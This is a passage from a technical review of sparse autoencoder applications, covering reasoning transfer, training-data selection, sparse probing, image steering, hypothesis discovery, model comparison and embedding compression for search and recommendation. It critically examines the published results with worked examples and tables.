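Another possibility is that the adapters overcompensate for what the SAE loses. Suppose the SAE passes on only 80% of the signal that favours one next token over another. The adapters can restore the original prediction by making the signal 1.25 times stronger, but it is then too strong once the SAE is removed. If the two tokens' scores differed by 2 in the original model, they now differ by 2.5, and the probability of the favoured token rises from 88% to 92%. A reasoning model draws thousands of tokens at random from its predictions,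 so more confident predictions could reduce mistakes. Nobody has shown that this happens in Resa, but sampling less randomly from the unchanged model would be an easy test.

Some of Resa's results fit a general effect of this kind better than they fit a transfer of reasoning. The general-purpose SAE, which had no extra training on the questions, produced more than half of the improvement. Adapters trained on a plain Qwen model, which lacks R1-Distill's reasoning training, also raised R1-Distill's average, to 47.5%. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that reasoning is a portable skill, but it could also mean that the source of the features hardly matters.

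They also tried to predict which layers would work best by counting the latents that were active only at the markers around the model's reasoning. The best layer had none of these latents, and the layer with the most gave an average result. They then fitted three bell curves to the counts and three to the scores. The curves had similar centres, at about layers 5, 14.5 and 23 for the counts and 6, 15 and 23 for the scores. But the scores barely vary between layers, and splitting layers 2 to 27 into equal thirds also gives centres of about 6, 14.5 and 23, so the match is weak evidence that the counts predict which layers work best.

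### What a score on 30 questions can show

The summary of *Resa* highlights scores of 43.33% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 90% on AMC 2023, an easier one, but no single model achieved both. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so 43.33% is 13 correct answers, compared with 7 for the unchanged model.

If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, 13 correct out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy from 27% to 61%, and 7 out of 30 with one from 12% to 41%, so the ranges overlap widely. Wang and colleagues also trained 26 versions that differed only in the SAE's layer. These versions got between 6 and 13 answers right, with an average just under 10, which puts the highlighted score of 13 at the top of this range.

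The average over six tests is steadier, but half of its weight comes from the two AIME tests and AMC 2023, which together have only 100 questions. Nine more correct answers on those questions account for two-thirds of the gain of the version that scored 48.1%.

Another comparison also suggests that the averages are very noisy. With R1-Distill as the source, fine-tuning the general-purpose SAE gave an average of 44.7%. Using a source model after a single step of reinforcement learning, which can hardly have changed it, gave 48.0%. After ten steps, the average was 44.4%.

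The improvement is probably not all due to chance, because all 26 versions scored above the unchanged model, by about 6 points on average. But all 26 were compared with the same baseline score, which one unlucky run could have made too low. A fair comparison would sample many answers to each question from every model and average the results. This would make the study considerably more expensive, since evaluating a Resa model once already cost $4 to $6, several times as much as training it.

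### Choosing training examples by their features

An SAE can also decide which examples a model trains on, without touching the model itself. In 2025, Yang and colleagues built small instruction-tuning sets by adding examples whose active latents were still missing from the set. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, object that this treats a barely active latent like a strong one. Their method ranks each latent i by

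importance_i = mean_i · ‖d_i‖ / H_i

The mean is the latent's average value over the dataset, ‖d_i‖ is the length of its decoder direction, and H_i is the entropy of its values when it is active, which is low if they vary little. Two latents with decoder directions of length 1, average values of 2, and entropies of 1 and 4 have scores of 2 and 0.5, respectively. Latents therefore rank higher if they are strong, are active often, and vary little when active.

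Swift and Psounis ran each dataset through Gemma 3 12B and a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. They kept the four highest-ranked latents, added a fifth at random for variety, and selected the 100 examples on which these latents were most active at the last token. They then used LoRA to fine-tune other models on those examples, each cut to 256 tokens.

In the table, the number before the slash is the AlpacaEval score, and the number after it is the average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard benchmarks. GRAPE selects examples close to what the model would already write, and S2L selects them based on how a smaller model learns each one. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the UltraChat dataset, and Qwen 3 8B was trained on Alpaca.

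| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 0.31 / 26.9 | 12.2 / 42.6 |
| 100 random examples | 0.00 / 24.1 | 12.0 / 40.8 |
| GRAPE, 100 examples | 0.28 / 23.9 | 15.6 / 41.1 |
| S2L, 100 examples | 0.55 / 24.0 | 14.8 / 41.1 |
| Follow the Features, 100 examples | 0.95 / 23.7 | 13.7 / 41.2 |

The Llama results are weak evidence about performance on AlpacaEval, because even the best score is equivalent to winning about three of the 300 prompts. Swift and Psounis report that their method beats GRAPE by over 230% in the harmonic mean of the two scores, but that lead amounts to about two prompts. On AlpacaEval with Qwen, their method did slightly better than random selection but worse than GRAPE and S2L. All three methods beat training on the whole dataset, so that advantage isn't specific to SAEs. On the Leaderboard, training on the whole dataset was best for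 both models.

The same four latents ranked highest for both datasets. They may represent something common to most instruction data, in which case they can't be used to identify what is valuable in a particular dataset. To test this, someone could rank the examples by four randomly chosen common latents and compare the results.

The savings are also smaller than training on only 100 examples might suggest, because the method must first run Gemma over the full dataset to choose them. Running Gemma only up to its middle layer takes roughly a third of the computation of one pass of LoRA training on the same text with an 8-billion-parameter model. This selection step is more worthwhile if a developer can use the chosen examples to train several models.

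## Classifying inputs and finding patterns in data

An SAE can also help analyse data without changing any model. Sometimes the user wants to detect a known concept, such as harmful intent, in new inputs. Other times the user wants to discover concepts that nobody has named yet. For example, a newspaper may know which headlines attracted the most clicks and want to find out what those headlines have in common. SAEs have mostly disappointed at detection. Results on discovery are more encouraging, but fewer of them include careful comparisons.

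### Training a sparse probe

An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B learns a weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in an activation, while a sparse probe learns weights for only a few SAE latents. If one latent already represents the concept, the sparse probe should need few examples and be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea with the following procedure:

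1. Run the model on each labelled text and keep the activation at the last token, which can carry information from the whole text.
2. Encode the activations with the SAE, and keep the m latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those latents, with an L1 penalty on the weights.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty on validation data, and measure the result on separate test data.

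Each probe was evaluated by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The test covered 113 datasets, with texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. The tasks ranged from simple ones, such as recognising the names of basketball players, to harder ones, such as judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B with Top-K SAEs.

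A user can train several kinds of probe and keep the one that does best on validation data, so Kantamneni and colleagues measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the chosen probe's test score. The other options were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all trained on the raw activations.

With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. The average test score fell slightly, so the SAE probes that scored best on validation data gave no advantage on new data. Probes did better when they used more latents and when the SAE had more active latents per token, while dictionary width made little difference.

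### Scarce data, wrong labels and shifted inputs

An SAE adds little to a probe on raw activations when training data is plentiful, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the task harder. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. None of these changes gave SAE probes a meaningful advantage on average, although the procedure selected SAE probes on up to 40 datasets when data was scarce or unbalanced.

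They also trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered inputs, such as translated texts or names written differently. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on these inputs. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

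Irrelevant latents seem to explain only a small part of this weakness. For three of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. On two of the tasks, this raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. The living-room latent was relevant to the task but too narrow.

### Where SAE probes did better

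The most interesting success was on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent activated on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it did not match the labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. On that 25%, the latent matched the vote more often than a larger SAE probe did, and much more often than logistic regression did.

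However, the three classifiers were about equally accurate across all the sentences, again taking the vote as correct. The latent must therefore have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels were right. A classifier with only one latent has little capacity to learn either the wrong labels or the rest of the task. Logistic regression also flagged many of the suspicious sentences, so finding the problem did not require an SAE.

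Using every token, not only the last one, seemed to help SAEs more. In 2024 Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a stronger baseline, which learns which tokens to attend to:

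score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, the learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and v is an ordinary probe direction. With this option available, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. Bricken and colleagues had compared their probe with one that took the maximum of each raw activation number over the text. That is a weak baseline, because a single activation number usually has no meaning of its own.

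Newer SAE designs may be slightly better for probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found a small upward trend that was not statistically significant. They add that even a perfect dictionary might help only a little, since linear probes already work well.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a practical task. They trained probes on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. They expected sparse probes to have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of request, so they used new sources of prompts and new jailbreaks (text designed to stop a model from refusing) in the final test. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous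 instruction.

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training set. A probe using about 20 latents fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information, and this loss matters more when the inputs change. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which removes any limit on the number of latents. Their AUC was lower than that of probes trained on the original activations by only 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on the shifted data. Harmful intent may also be too loosely defined for a few latents to capture, and the team suspects that several such causes contributed.

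The SAE did help them clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests represented question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE.

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The probing result alone would not have led to this decision, but other groups had reported negative results on probing, unlearning and steering at around the same time. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They still saw a use for SAEs in tasks such as exploring unexplained behaviour.

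Google DeepMind kept working on SAEs after that. It later released Gemma Scope 2, and in December 2025 team members Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda co-authored a toolkit for exploring text data with SAEs, but neither release reverses the finding about probes.

### Strengthening the active features of an image

An SAE can also change the input to an existing classifier. Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), which Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, introduced, does this for CLIP, the image model from the previous section that classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases. They train a Top-K SAE on CLIP's vectors for unlabelled pictures. For a new picture, they multiply all its active latents by γ, decode the result, and subtract the ordinary reconstruction. They add this difference to the original vector x with a strength of λ:

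x′ = x + λ(γ − 1) W_dec z

Finally, they rescale x′ to the length of x. In the following table, the two reconstruction methods replace the picture's vector with the SAE's output, while VS2 keeps the original vector and adds to it. C-TPT adjusts the text prompt separately for each picture. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, and the other two collections contain small pictures of many kinds of objects. Each figure is the percentage of pictures that CLIP ViT-B/32 classifies correctly.

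| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.1 | 51.8 | 56.6 |
| SAE reconstruction | 58.2 | 48.1 | 36.3 |
| Reconstruction with latents multiplied by 1.5 | 62.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| VS2 | 64.5 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| C-TPT | 64.9 | 52.5 | 63.2 |

VS2 also beat the unchanged model on six more collections when the SAE was trained on unlabelled pictures from the same collection. It adds less than 0.1% to the computation, whereas methods like C-TPT need many extra passes through the model. Finding the best γ and λ requires some labelled pictures, but every combination that Chatzoudis and colleagues tried on the three collections in the table beat the unchanged model.

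It is less clear that the gain comes from the SAE's features. With x̂ as the SAE's reconstruction, W_dec z equals x̂ − b_pre, so Chatzoudis and colleagues can rewrite the edit as

x′ = x + α(x − b_pre) + α(x̂ − x), where α = λ(γ − 1)

The offset b_pre starts as the average vector and should stay close to it. Apart from the reconstruction error, VS2 therefore moves each picture's vector away from the average. On CIFAR-100 the best settings were γ = 1.5 and λ = 2.1, which give α = 1.05, so the edit roughly doubles the vector's distance from b_pre.

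An invented example shows how this can correct a mistake. Suppose the average vector is (4, 0) and a picture of a tractor has the vector (4, 1). The phrase for "lawn mower" points along (1, 0) and the phrase for "tractor" along (0.8, 0.6). The picture's dot products with them are 4 and 3.8, so CLIP classifies it as "lawn mower". Moving the picture's vector away from the average with α = 1 gives (4, 2), which changes the dot products to 4 and 4.4 and the classification to "tractor". In the real experiment, accuracy on tractors rose from 55% to 80%, and before the change CLIP had most often mistaken them for lawn mowers.

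The same movement requires only the average vector, not an SAE, but the published comparisons do not include that control. Another result suggests that the particular latents matter little. Thirteen SAEs with different widths and values of k all reached between 64.1% and 64.6% on CIFAR-100, even though the cosine similarities between the directions they added were as low as 0.14.

The SAE's unexplained variance can help identify pictures where the edit is likely to reduce accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on all three collections in the table and applied it to others. On photographs of aircraft, the edit lowered accuracy from 24.9% to 18.6%. They then skipped the edit for any picture whose unexplained variance exceeded a threshold, which they set without labels. A strict threshold left all the aircraft pictures unedited and restored the original accuracy, but it also lost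 most of the edit's benefit on some other collections.

A variant of VS2 gained up to 21.4 percentage points, but it used the true labels of similar training pictures. The same procedure with plain CLIP vectors gained 20.2 points in that case, so most of the improvement came from the labelled pictures.

### From a collection of texts to a tested hypothesis

For discovery, the user starts with an outcome instead of a concept. HypotheSAEs, which Rajiv Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses an SAE to suggest what in a collection of texts might predict that outcome. For the newspaper, the full process would be:

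1. Turn each headline into an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text.
2. Train an SAE on these embeddings.
3. Select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
4. Ask a language model what distinguishes headlines that strongly activate a selected latent from headlines that do not activate it. Its answer, such as "expresses surprise", becomes a hypothesis.
5. Have a language model mark which headlines in a held-out set express surprise, and test whether those headlines received more clicks.

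*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) gives the lasso as an example of a method for step 3. The lasso is a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its weights β_i:

minimise Σ (y − β_0 − Σ β_i z_i)² + λ Σ |β_i|

Here y is the outcome for one text, the outer sum in the first term runs over the texts, and the penalty sets most weights to zero. Any other statistical model can replace the lasso, so the user can also account for known influences. For instance, if sports headlines attract more clicks and also contain more exclamation marks, a latent for exclamation marks may predict clicks only because it indicates sport. Adding each article's subject to the regression favours latents that help predict clicks beyond what the subject already predicts.

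The last step tests the description without using the latent. A latent that misses half of the headlines that express surprise would be a poor detector, but a researcher can still get the right idea from it. If the description is wrong, the held-out test will probably show no effect.

In a search over thousands of latents, some will predict clicks only by chance. Dividing the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests guards against this, and with held-out data the user only has to correct for the few hypotheses that reach the last step. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead takes its dictionary from an SAE trained on an outside corpus and formally tests many concepts at once. Because that dictionary is fixed in advance, it can't fit chance patterns in the data under study.

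*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises how HypotheSAEs compared with selecting features directly from the embeddings, prompting a language model for ideas, topic modelling, and counting short word sequences. HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. These comparisons are the best evidence so far that an SAE contributes to discovery, although the summary comes from the researchers who built the method.

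In another study, Movva and colleagues looked for features that predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers stressing environmental sustainability. A developer training on such data would want to know this beforehand but might not think to test for it.

### Finding how language models differ

Sparse autoencoder features can also show how texts written by different models differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which describes the toolkit that Smith and Nanda worked on, lists differences between the answers of several chatbots. Grok-4 asked the user for more context or details far more often than GPT-5, with a gap of 45.6 (apparently in percentage points). GPT-OSS-120B used tables much more than one of the Qwen models, with a gap of 38.1. These habits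 are easy to recognise once identified, and a language model can then count them directly in new answers.

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, look instead for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They took about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and academic writing. For each word, they combined a 768-number embedding of the word in context with the probability each of the two models gave it. They then trained a BatchTopK SAE with 3,000 latents and k = 50 on these 770-number vectors. Two numbers out of 770 would barely affect the reconstruction error, so they scaled the probabilities up to make up 70% of each vector's total magnitude.

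For each latent, Tjuatja and Neubig collected up to 50 of the words that activated it most. They kept the latent only if the median difference between the probabilities the two models gave these words exceeded 0.1, or if one model typically gave the words more than e (about 2.7) times the probability that the other did. A language model then described each group of words and checked the description a second time. Tjuatja and Neubig corrected or discarded the remaining bad descriptions by hand.

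Researchers used the method to compare Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at dialect, unusual spellings and the formatting of bibliographies. The chat version of the smaller Llama model predicted text worse overall than the base version, with a perplexity of 13.9 against 9.9, but did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished them. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost equal perplexities but differed on more features than any other pair, so an average score can hide many differences that cancel out.

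These differences are probably exaggerated. The SAE receives the two probabilities as input, and Tjuatja and Neubig then measured the differences on the same words they had trained it on. Even if two models differed only by random noise, grouping words partly by that noise would produce groups on which one model seemed better. Requiring each group to have a coherent description removes some of these groups, but measuring the differences on new text would be a better check.

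Tjuatja and Neubig also tested some of the findings on generated text. They used the features that separate the two 13-billion-parameter models to predict which model would write each of eight strings more often, then compared 500 freely generated texts from each model. Six predictions held at the 5% significance level. Three of them (tabs and "https" for Llama, commas for OLMo) still held after correcting for eight tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.6%. The features therefore predict some differences in what the models write, at least for formatting.

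### A case from protein research

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. In 2025 Elana Simon and James Zou introduced InterPLM, which trains SAEs on the activations of one such model, ESM-2. They checked the latents against Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists record features such as binding sites. A latent matches a recorded feature if it activates on the amino acids labeled with that feature and rarely on others.

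This is firmer evidence than an automatic description because the annotations existed before the SAE, but it can only confirm features that biologists already know. If a latent activates on a protein that lacks the expected annotation, the latent may be wrong or the database may be incomplete, and deciding which requires other evidence. Etowah Adams and colleagues used SAEs on protein models in a way closer to HypotheSAEs. According to Peng and colleagues, Adams's team identified latents that predict properties such as stability at high temperatures, which suggest hypotheses about how a protein's structure determines its function.

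### Are SAEs better for unknown concepts?

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts than for acting on concepts the user specifies at the start. SAEs lose to simpler methods in probing, unlearning and the AxBench steering tests, where the concept is given, but do well in hypothesis generation, where the task is to find it. The researchers call a concept unknown if the user could not have specified it in advance as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar, as surprise is to anyone who studies headlines.

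They give two main reasons. An SAE's latents contain no more information about a concept than the activation they come from, so a probe on the latents starts at a disadvantage. In discovery, however, the user has to search an enormous number of possible concepts, and an SAE narrows them to a fairly precise list that is short enough to search. Mistakes also matter less in discovery because the user can check each candidate afterwards, whereas a detector that relies on an unreliable latent is itself unreliable.

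A representation with less information can still produce better probes when examples are few, if what it discards is mostly irrelevant, so the argument about information is weaker than it looks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested scarce data for this reason and found that current SAEs don't bring this benefit. Smith and colleagues' tests on reconstructions show that the information an SAE discards can matter.

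The pattern has exceptions. An artistic style is a known concept, yet the SAE method beat most fine-tuning methods at removing styles from an image generator. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts. VS2 is harder to place because it improves the detection of known classes without selecting a latent for any of them, and it may not need the SAE.

Finding patterns in data has not always required an SAE. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried to distinguish human-written from AI-written text, an SAE latent for punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. This revealed that the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. However, a probe gives only one direction,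 so the first flaw in the dataset might have masked a second, whereas an SAE can list several flaws separately.

*BEHAVIORBOX* shows that an SAE can find differences between models, but it does not show that clustering the same vectors would find fewer. No one has shown that discovery needs a fully trained dictionary either, and the partly random controls described earlier also produced many readable latents. The known-versus-unknown distinction is a reasonable guide to where an SAE is worth trying, but the evidence that SAEs help with discovery comes mainly from HypotheSAEs. A stronger test would give the same outcome data to an SAE, a clustering method and a partly random dictionary, allow each the same number of hypotheses, and count how many hold up on new data.

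## Compressing embeddings for search and recommendation

Search engines and recommender systems can use an SAE to compress their embeddings. These systems store an embedding for every document, product or video, compare each query with the stored vectors, usually by dot product, and return the closest items. With 100 million items, the vectors can take up hundreds of gigabytes. A Top-K code shrinks each vector to k values and their positions. Nobody has to read the latents for this to work, but *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) uses them to explain the results of medical searches.

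### What a sparse code stores

An embedding of 768 numbers at 4 bytes each takes 3,072 bytes. A code with 32 active latents stores a 4-byte value and a 2-byte position for each, so it takes 32 × 6 = 192 bytes, or 1/16 of the embedding's size. Two bytes are enough to number 65,536 latents. Common software uses 4 bytes per position, which raises the code's size to 256 bytes, or 1/12 of the embedding's size.

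The same 256 bytes could hold 64 four-byte numbers. Papers often compare a code with k active latents to a dense vector of k numbers, which lets the sparse code use up to twice as much storage.

Rounding also compresses embeddings, by storing each of the 768 numbers in one byte instead of four. It needs no training and takes 768 bytes per embedding. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) found in *PUMA* that this kind of rounding changed search quality by at most 0.1 points on nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the first ten results are ordered. The 192-byte code is a quarter the size of the rounded vector. If the code's values also fit in one byte each, it takes 96 bytes, an eighth the size of the rounded vector.

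### Searching with an inverted index

*Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) describes an inverted index as keeping one list for each component of the sparse vector. Here each component is a latent, and its list contains every item in which it is active, with its value in that item. A search reads only the lists for the query's active latents and, for each item in them, adds up the products of the query's and the item's values.

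Suppose a million items use 16,384 latents equally often, with k = 32. Each latent's list then has about 1,950 entries, and a query reads 32 lists, or about 62,500 entries. Comparing the query with a million dense vectors of 768 numbers takes 768 million multiplications. Some indexes save more work by skipping blocks of a list that cannot contain a top result. *No More K-means* (2026) builds an inverted index on SAE latents for systems that store several vectors per document. The index replaces a slow clustering step in those systems.

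Real speedups are much smaller than these counts suggest. Processors can quickly multiply long rows of numbers stored side by side in memory, while sparse arithmetic has to match positions and jump between memory locations. In Attimonelli and colleagues' tests, which scored every item without an approximate index, sparse search took 17.3 seconds on 542,000 images and dense search took 423.8 seconds. On 5,000 images, dense search was faster.

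The speed advantage of sparse codes also shrinks as k grows. In *CSRv2*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed searches over a million items. Sparse codes with k = 2 took 0.23 milliseconds per query, compared with 1.40 for dense vectors of two numbers. At k = 64, the times were 3.2 and 4.0 milliseconds, although the sparse codes took more storage.

Large systems often use approximate search, for example with a graph that links similar items so that a query visits only a few of them. These graphs work with both dense and sparse vectors. Most published speedups are for exact sparse search over exact dense search, so they don't show how much a system that already uses a graph would gain.

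### Why low reconstruction error is not enough

A search must rank the right items first, so the codes have to preserve the order of the similarities between the original embeddings. Ordinary SAE training minimises the squared reconstruction error of each vector separately. Even if every reconstruction is perfect, the search can rank items in the wrong order, because it compares the codes z rather than the reconstructions.

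In an invented example, latent 1 represents "running shoes" and latent 2 represents "trainers". Their decoder directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9. Latent 3 represents something unrelated, and its decoder direction is at right angles to the other two.

| Item | Active latents | Original dot product with query | Dot product of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Latent 1 at 1.0 | n/a | n/a |
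| A | Latent 2 at 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | Latent 1 at 0.3, latent 3 at 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The SAE reconstructs all three vectors exactly, but the search now ranks B above A. Feature splitting makes such cases more likely. The dot product of two reconstructions is z_qᵀ(W_decᵀW_dec)z_d. This equals z_q · z_d for all codes only if the decoder directions are at right angles to each other, which is impossible when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions.

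Imperfect reconstruction can also change the order of results. If the best two results have similarities of 0.82 and 0.81, a small error can swap them, and the squared error doesn't show whether this happened.

### Contrastive Sparse Representation

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, add a loss on the codes themselves. Their method, Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), leaves the embedding model frozen and trains a Top-K SAE on its output, usually with four times as many latents as the embedding has numbers. To the usual reconstruction and auxiliary losses it adds

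L_con = −(1/B) Σ_i log [ exp(z_i · z_i⁺) / (exp(z_i · z_i⁺) + Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j)) ]

Here B is the number of items in a batch, z_i⁺ is the code of a matching item, and j runs over the items that should not match. If the data has labels, a matching item is one from the same class; otherwise, the published formula matches each code with itself.

The loss falls when matching pairs of items have a high dot product and other pairs have a low one. Since no latent value is negative, two codes have a dot product of zero only if they share no active latent. Training therefore pushes unrelated items towards different latents, which also makes the codes use more of the dictionary.

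The main alternative to CSR is the Matryoshka embedding, which Aditya Kusupati and colleagues introduced in 2022. They train the embedding model so that the first 8, 16 or 32 numbers of its output also work as a short embedding. Matryoshka SAEs apply the same nesting to a dictionary. Matryoshka embeddings require training the whole model, while CSR takes about half an hour to train on ImageNet with one graphics card.

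The next table rearranges Wen and colleagues' ImageNet results by storage, counting 4 bytes for each value and each position. The score is the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour in the training set has the right class. The full embedding of 2,048 numbers takes 8,192 bytes and scores 71.2%.

| Bytes | Matryoshka | Plain Top-K SAE | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67.9 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| 128 | 69.5 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
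| 256 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| 512 | 70.5 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| 1,024 | 70.6 | 69.7 | 71.0 |

CSR scores 5.6 points higher when it uses eight active latents and the other method uses eight dense numbers. With equal storage, the two methods score about the same up to 256 bytes, and CSR is slightly ahead after that. CSR's clearer advantage on these images is that it doesn't require retraining the embedding model.

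The contrastive loss matters more for text search. Wen and colleagues compressed the 4,096-number embeddings of NV-Embed-V2, a text embedding model, to 32 active features each (k = 32). The scores are nDCG@10.

| Method | FiQA (finance) | NFCorpus (medicine) | SciFact (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 62.7 | 44.0 | 77.9 |
| Plain Top-K SAE | 49.2 | 35.1 | 66.0 |
| CSR | 57.5 | 38.1 | 71.2 |

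Training with this loss recovered between a third and almost two-thirds of what the plain SAE had lost. Wen and colleagues claim a 61-fold speedup over the full embedding at matched performance, but their table shows a 37.6-fold speedup. Search quality also fell by 5 to 7 points. Their text comparison with Matryoshka is weak evidence too, because the Matryoshka embeddings came from other models.

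### CSRv2 and very short codes

Guo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CSR, later compared the methods on one embedding model, e5-Mistral-7B. CSRv2, their successor to CSR, makes three changes. It starts training with k = 64 and gradually lowers k to the target. It uses labelled pairs, such as a question and its correct document, in the contrastive loss. It also fine-tunes the embedding model itself with LoRA.

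The table gives their average nDCG@10 on eight search datasets, again arranged by storage. The full embedding scores 49.4.

| Bytes | Matryoshka | CSR | CSRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.6 | 16.1 | 37.5 |
| 64 | 34.3 | 31.6 | 42.7 |
| 256 | 44.1 | 43.2 | 46.6 |
| 1,024 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 48.3 |

For search, the original CSR does no better than Matryoshka at equal storage, and clearly worse when the codes are very short. It does far better than Matryoshka on classification (77.1% against 66.6% at 256 bytes), where an item only has to be near others of its class. CSRv2 is the best of the three at every size in the table, but it requires training the embedding model, which is less convenient than keeping it frozen. A version that keeps the model frozen about equaled Matryoshka at 128 bytes (39.6 against 39.7) and beat it at 512 bytes (47.9 against 46.1).

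In one comparison, Guo and colleagues give methods a "fixed memory cost" of 64 bits, counting one bit for each of 64 active latents but not the bits needed to record which latents are active. With 16,384 latents, that takes another 14 bits per active latent, so the full code needs 960 bits. This makes the comparison unsuitable for planning storage.

### CompresSAE in a live recommender

Recombee, a company that runs recommender systems for other businesses, tested sparse codes on real users. Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025), in *The Future is Sparse*, describe its method, CompresSAE, which differs from a standard Top-K SAE in two main ways. It keeps the k values that are largest in absolute size, so latents can be negative. It also replaces the squared error with the cosine distance

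L = 1 − (x · x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

because the search uses only the directions of the vectors. Training converged in about 100 seconds on one graphics card.

The test covered a media catalogue of roughly 100 million items, with about 8.5 million users for each embedding. The baseline was the number of clicks per recommendation shown with the old embedding, SBERT.

| Embedding | Change in click rate | Size per 100 million items |
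|---|---|---|
| SBERT, 512 numbers | n/a | 204.8 GB |
| Nomic, 768 numbers | +4.86% | 307.2 GB |
| Nomic, first 64 numbers (Matryoshka) | +1.89% | 25.6 GB |
| Nomic, CompresSAE with k = 32 | +3.44% | 25.6 GB |

CompresSAE kept 71% of the gain from the better embedding and the Matryoshka version kept 39%, a statistically significant difference. This is the strongest evidence here that sparse codes are useful in practice, because the test compared embeddings of equal size and measured what users did. But it left out an obvious alternative, which is to keep the first 256 numbers of the Nomic embedding and round each to one byte. That would also take 25.6 GB.

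Kasalický and colleagues also compared the reconstructions instead of the codes, using the formula with W_decᵀW_dec above. This method gave the best accuracy for its size in their offline tests, and it would rank A above B in the shoe example. Computing it separately for each query-item pair takes about k² = 1,024 multiplications for k = 32, more than the 768 of the original dot product. A system could calculate (W_decᵀW_dec)z_q once per query, and then each item would need only 32 multiplications and a division by its stored length. This makes the query dense, though, so an inverted index would have to read almost every list.

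To recommend new items that no user has clicked on yet, *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) trains sparse embeddings directly instead of compressing existing ones.

### Preserving the scores directly

PUMA, the method of Attimonelli and colleagues, compresses embeddings of pictures and text. One term of its loss penalises any difference between the sparse and the original score:

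L_dist = (z_q · z_d − x_q · x_d)²

Other terms cover reconstruction, dead latents, the contrastive loss, and whether a query and its matching picture activate the same latents. Without the last term, an SAE may learn separate latents for text and pictures, which gives a caption and its photograph a low score.

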